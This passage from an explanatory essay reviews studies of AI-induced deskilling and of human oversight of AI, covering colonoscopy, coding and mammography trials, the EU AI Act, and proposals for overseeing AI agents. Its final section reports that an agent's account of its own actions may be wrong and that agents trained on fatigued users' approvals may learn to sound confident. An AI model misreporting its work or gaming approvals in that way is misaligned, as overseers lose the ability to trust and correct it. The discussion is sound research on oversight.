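A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last. The experienced doctors stayed at about 27% to 28% throughout.

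The two studies may not conflict. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade after doctors stop using AI. However, the software never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest loss or gain.

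People who use AI can fail to acquire new skills as well as lose existing ones. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether this happens in a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

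The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from fixing them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Anthropic reports that four engineers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. The quiz also measured what the engineers knew within minutes of the task, which may not predict what they would know months later.

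Other experiments have found the opposite effect. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the advantage remained a week later. Most of the people who gained had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan concludes that the effect of AI on unaided ability ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that it probably depends on how much of the thinking people still do. That explanation fits the results well, but no experiment in the review directly assigned how much of the thinking people did.

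### Jarrahi on skill atrophy

Jarrahi himself has become concerned that people lose skills when organisations hand work to AI agents. In Cognitive World's *Skill Atrophy*, he describes a vicious cycle in which people stop doing the difficult parts, so they get less practice and their judgement weakens. They then find it harder to tell good output from bad, and because checking it is slow and uncomfortable, they rely on the agent even more. He adds that agents produce too many plausible options, hide the steps people used to learn from, and tend to agree with their users.

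In his Kyndryl essay, Jarrahi uses the term "disaugmentation" for the "slow erosion of judgment, expertise, and discretion" in organisations that add AI without redesigning the work around it. Junior consultants, for example, may learn to polish an AI's text without learning to build an argument. Managers may not notice for a long time, because output is meanwhile becoming faster and cheaper to produce.

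The evidence supports parts of this cycle. The software engineers got less practice and were worse at finding errors, and the Polish doctors may have lost some of their skill. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether weaker skills made them rely on AI more. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, come closer with a year-long study of cancer specialists. They report that early gains hid a gradual dulling of expert judgement ("intuition rust"), which later developed into skill atrophy.

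Jarrahi's main remedy is that people who are still learning should attempt a task themselves before they see the AI's output. He also wants people to answer a few questions, such as what would change their minds, before they approve an important decision. He thinks AI systems should show their main assumptions when the stakes are high and challenge users more often, and that organisations should train people to evaluate AI output using drills with known answers. In the Kyndryl essay he adds that people and AI can work on the same problem separately and then compare results, as two radiologists and an AI did in a Swedish breast-screening trial.

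Jarrahi cites no experiment that tests whether these remedies preserve skills. ChatBench participants answered before seeing the AI's response, but those using GPT-4o still did worse than GPT-4o alone. An initial attempt is therefore not enough to produce synergy, though it may still protect skills, which ChatBench did not measure.

Experiments on similar ideas are more encouraging. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. In another trial, Bastani and colleagues had about a thousand high-school students practise mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice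 and showed no detectable loss in the exam. Both trials made people do much of the work themselves, as Jarrahi recommends, but neither compared people's attempts before and after they saw the AI's output.

Showing people how they are using AI may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some received feedback between exercises on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and they did better on a later test without AI. Offering extra points for using less help had no detectable effect.

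But questions that make people think are not always enough. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also reviews, Alsaiari and colleagues found that the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high after direct advice as after prompts that only asked them to reflect. Novices often did not know what to do with the prompts. Jarrahi's questions before a decision may therefore work better for people who already know the subject.

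Most of these experiments are about people learning something new, and they give little evidence about how an experienced doctor can keep a skill over many years. In the June 2026 article that Scientific American reproduced, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, says there is "no established solution against deskilling".

The evidence therefore supports the weak reading of the 2022 article. AI usually helps people do better work while they have it. The strong reading is true of some pairs, especially when the person is better than the AI, but it is false on average. Even the weak reading needs qualifying, because Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands describe AI as extending people's abilities, and most of these experiments measure only the work people produce with its help. Whether people also become more capable when working without AI seems to depend on how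 much of the work they still do themselves.

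## How does mutual augmentation relate to human oversight?

Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands write that in many real settings people must "stay in the loop", because a system without them could not adapt to new tasks and environments. This reason is about performance, and it weakens as AI gets better at adapting. But lawmakers usually want people involved to prevent harm and to have someone answer for the decision. A person who can stop a rare but serious mistake might be worth having even if they don't improve the system's average accuracy.

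### What lawmakers expect of people

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

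Under the more detailed requirements, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. An official with two minutes per case may understand automation bias and still lack the time to check the system's output.

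Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that such oversight works. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 insist on human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

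Green also argues that the policies make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if the score must not change the sentence, judges have no reason to consult it. The person using a system may also take the blame for other people's decisions. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had himself estimated the system's error rate at 96%.

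He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval.

Green's evidence is a problem for the 2022 article too. Jarrahi, Lutz and Newlands expect people to supply the context that AI leaves out, but Green cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else. His conclusion is a little too general, however, since he mentions one study in which child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania did override many of an algorithm's errors. And a public review before adoption can establish whether the people assigned to catch mistakes are likely to succeed, but it cannot catch a mistake in a particular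 case afterwards.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, comes to similar conclusions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists several mistaken assumptions, including that systems combining people and machines work better. This assumption relies on machines handling structured tasks and humans handling nuance, which is close to the division of labour that Jarrahi proposed in 2018. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically while pilots were supposed to deal with anything unusual. The pilots had too little training and information to override it reliably, and two aircraft crashed. This is an argument only against careless combinations, and the experiments on synergy support the same conclusion.

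Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, real authority to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. Advisers at Polish job centres could formally overrule a program that sorted the unemployed into categories, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Contextual judgement, which Jarrahi counts among people's main strengths, would not have been enough to make their oversight effective.

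### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clarify what "in the loop" means. They define a human-in-the-loop as someone whose contribution the process needs in order to produce an output, and compare this person to a gate. A human-on-the-loop is more like a switch, able to stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. A car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes has the driver in the loop. If the same car chooses its own route unless the driver objects, the driver is on the loop for routing.

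Baum and Laux classify human oversight as a kind of switch. An overseer must be able to intervene, and must also be prepared to monitor the system and reduce its risks substantially. Someone who has to approve every decision but does so without looking is therefore in the loop without overseeing anything. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since an official who must sign every decision and refuses to sign the bad ones does prevent harm. Baum and Laux would say that this official has two roles. The distinction is still useful because requiring a signature doesn't show that anyone is checking the decisions.

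A separate distinction concerns how people reach their judgments. In complementary intelligence, the person and the AI each form their own, and someone or something then combines them. In hybrid intelligence, the person thinks through the system. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means. If not, the pair is hybrid. This is a matter of degree, and it is independent of whether the person is a gate or a switch, so there are four combinations:

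| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A judge weighs a risk score alongside the rest of the case | A surgeon operates through a display that marks tissue boundaries nobody could otherwise see |
| **On the loop** | An operator watches warehouse robots and steps in when necessary | A doctor can overrule an intensive-care warning system that has shaped her own sense of danger |

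Baum and Laux use "hybrid intelligence" more narrowly than the 2022 article does. In the article's example of an assistant that filters information, the user and assistant are complementary by Baum and Laux's test, because a user who could read everything could in principle reach the same conclusions. The pair might become hybrid if, after years of reading only what the assistant selects, the user comes to see what matters in the assistant's terms.

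Being able to judge independently "in principle" is not enough for oversight, however. Someone whose assistant shows them 20 of 1,000 messages cannot tell whether it has hidden an important one unless they sometimes look through the rest. In practice, they rely on the selection they would need to check.

### Why oversight needs some independence

Baum and Laux warn that effective oversight requires a judgment at least partly independent of the system, and that hybrid intelligence erodes this independence. In their example, an intensive-care doctor has learned to recognize danger the way the warning system does, so she may miss the same patients it misses. Mutual augmentation makes this hard to avoid because people are supposed to learn from the AI. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves might have picked up its blind spots along with its ideas.

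But people can learn from a source and still criticise it, as students do when they find a mistake in a textbook. What matters is whether they still catch the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of those errors. The share of cases in which an error gets through is then

$$e \times m.$$

If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses a fifth of its errors, 2% of cases go wrong. If another reviewer has come to share the AI's blind spots and misses three fifths of its errors, 6% go wrong, even though this reviewer may well be the more skilful of the two when working alone. Augmentation therefore harms oversight only when it raises the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer misses, and a person who learns where the AI tends to fail will lower that share.

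### Jarrahi's criticism and the Swedish trial

In his Kyndryl essay, Jarrahi accepts that human-in-the-loop arrangements are useful for accountability and risk control, but he finds them "too narrow" because they treat people as "reviewers, approvers, or exception handlers". He wants people to give the AI feedback and context that improve both sides, and he thinks this would also help people learn when to trust the AI. Recruiters who defer to an AI's ranking of applicants stop learning from it, and an algorithm can no longer learn from forecasters who abandon it after seeing it make a mistake.

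The complaint applies to reviewing rather than to being in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, since the surgeon in their example is in the loop and does far more than approve. Jarrahi also concedes too much, because human approval controls risk only if the person sometimes withholds it, and the Detroit case suggests that "accountability" can mean little more than having someone to blame.

His example of a better arrangement is ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial at a Stockholm hospital. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on 55,581 women whose mammograms two radiologists and an AI each read without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. They could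 now see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. Because every image had all three readings, the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer readers:

| First readers | Cases for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

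Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased detected cancers by 4% (95% CI 0 to 9%) and slightly reduced recalls. The AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with roughly half the recalls, although radiologists still discussed every case it flagged. The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone but recalled 695 more women. Whether that counts as synergy depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm.

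These gains came from the AI and the radiologists making their judgments independently. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had passed. If the radiologists had seen the AI's result first, they might have missed some of those 23. In another experiment, which the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists became significantly less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms.

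The discussion stage had a different problem. About 40% of the cases that at least one radiologist had flagged led to a recall, but fewer than 5% of the 1,898 that only the AI had flagged did. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the doctors dismissed these too readily because they knew that two colleagues had not flagged them. Among the 87 women recalled on the AI's flag alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. That fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the doctors may have picked out the clearest cases.

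Jarrahi values the trial because comparing verdicts gives people a chance to learn. Dembrower and colleagues did not measure whether the radiologists learned anything, and the AI's threshold for flagging an image stayed fixed throughout. The trial is good evidence for letting people and AI judge separately before they confer, but it is not evidence of mutual augmentation. The trial also followed up only women who screened positive, so it does not show how many cancers all three readers missed.

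Arrangements other than separate readings can also work. In another Swedish trial, with 105,934 women, an AI scored each mammogram in the test group from 1 to 10, and only those scored 10 went to two radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that this group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings than the group with standard screening. The AI's scores determined how much human attention each image received, so people depended on the AI more than in Stockholm.

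### When AI agents do the work

A radiologist can quickly read a mammogram independently, but forming an independent judgment about an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, is much harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person using an agent usually also has to oversee it. The agent stops to ask for permission, and after enough requests people stop paying attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"). It produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and its report of what it did may be wrong. Each approval is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but a person who clicks through a hundred of them may never exercise any oversight.

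Mitchell and colleagues, like Jarrahi, expect people to lose the skills they need to correct the AI, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how the AI could get worse. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to sound confident. This would be mutual augmentation in reverse, because people and AI would make each other worse as they continue to interact. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility in a position paper and do not measure it.

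Like Jarrahi, they suggest that people form their own view first, and add that organisations could plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether anyone notices. Users would also take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. Other proposals would reduce the number of approvals. Developers could specify in advance what an agent may do without asking, and group related actions for review. Baum and Laux call setting such limits "anticipatory" oversight, and think it may still work where agents act too quickly for people to follow. But it protects only against dangers someone foresaw, so people still need to inspect what the agent did and revise the limits.

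Reviewing an AI's work afterwards is also difficult. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed a chat assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The assistant answered questions rather than carrying out long tasks, but Faas and colleagues expect this kind of review to become more common as agents spread. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and, above all, couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first.

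In week 9 the researchers revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments and added features to the review software. Tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to read and to share interesting ones with each other. Seeing the assistant change made the purpose of the work clearer to them, but they remained unsure whether their individual comments mattered. The study had only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new software, so it cannot show that these changes made tutors better at finding errors. But it suggests that Jarrahi's reciprocal learning could help oversight by giving reviewers a reason to keep paying attention.

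Some tutors also valued what they learned from the assistant. Faas and colleagues warn that making the work more instructive may make it more rewarding but may also lead reviewers to judge the assistant by standards they picked up from it. The tutors had no agreed standard of their own. They gave contradictory feedback, noticed it, and asked for guidance on how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can provide that guidance and that someone in charge has to decide what it should be.

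Baum and Laux suggest dividing the work when the person closest to the AI cannot be fully independent of it. That person would handle individual cases, while someone elsewhere in the organisation looked for patterns of error across many of them. The person handling cases could then learn as much as possible from the AI without being the only safeguard. Whoever looked for patterns would still need to know the work well enough to recognise a bad result, so the organisation would have to keep some people practising without AI.
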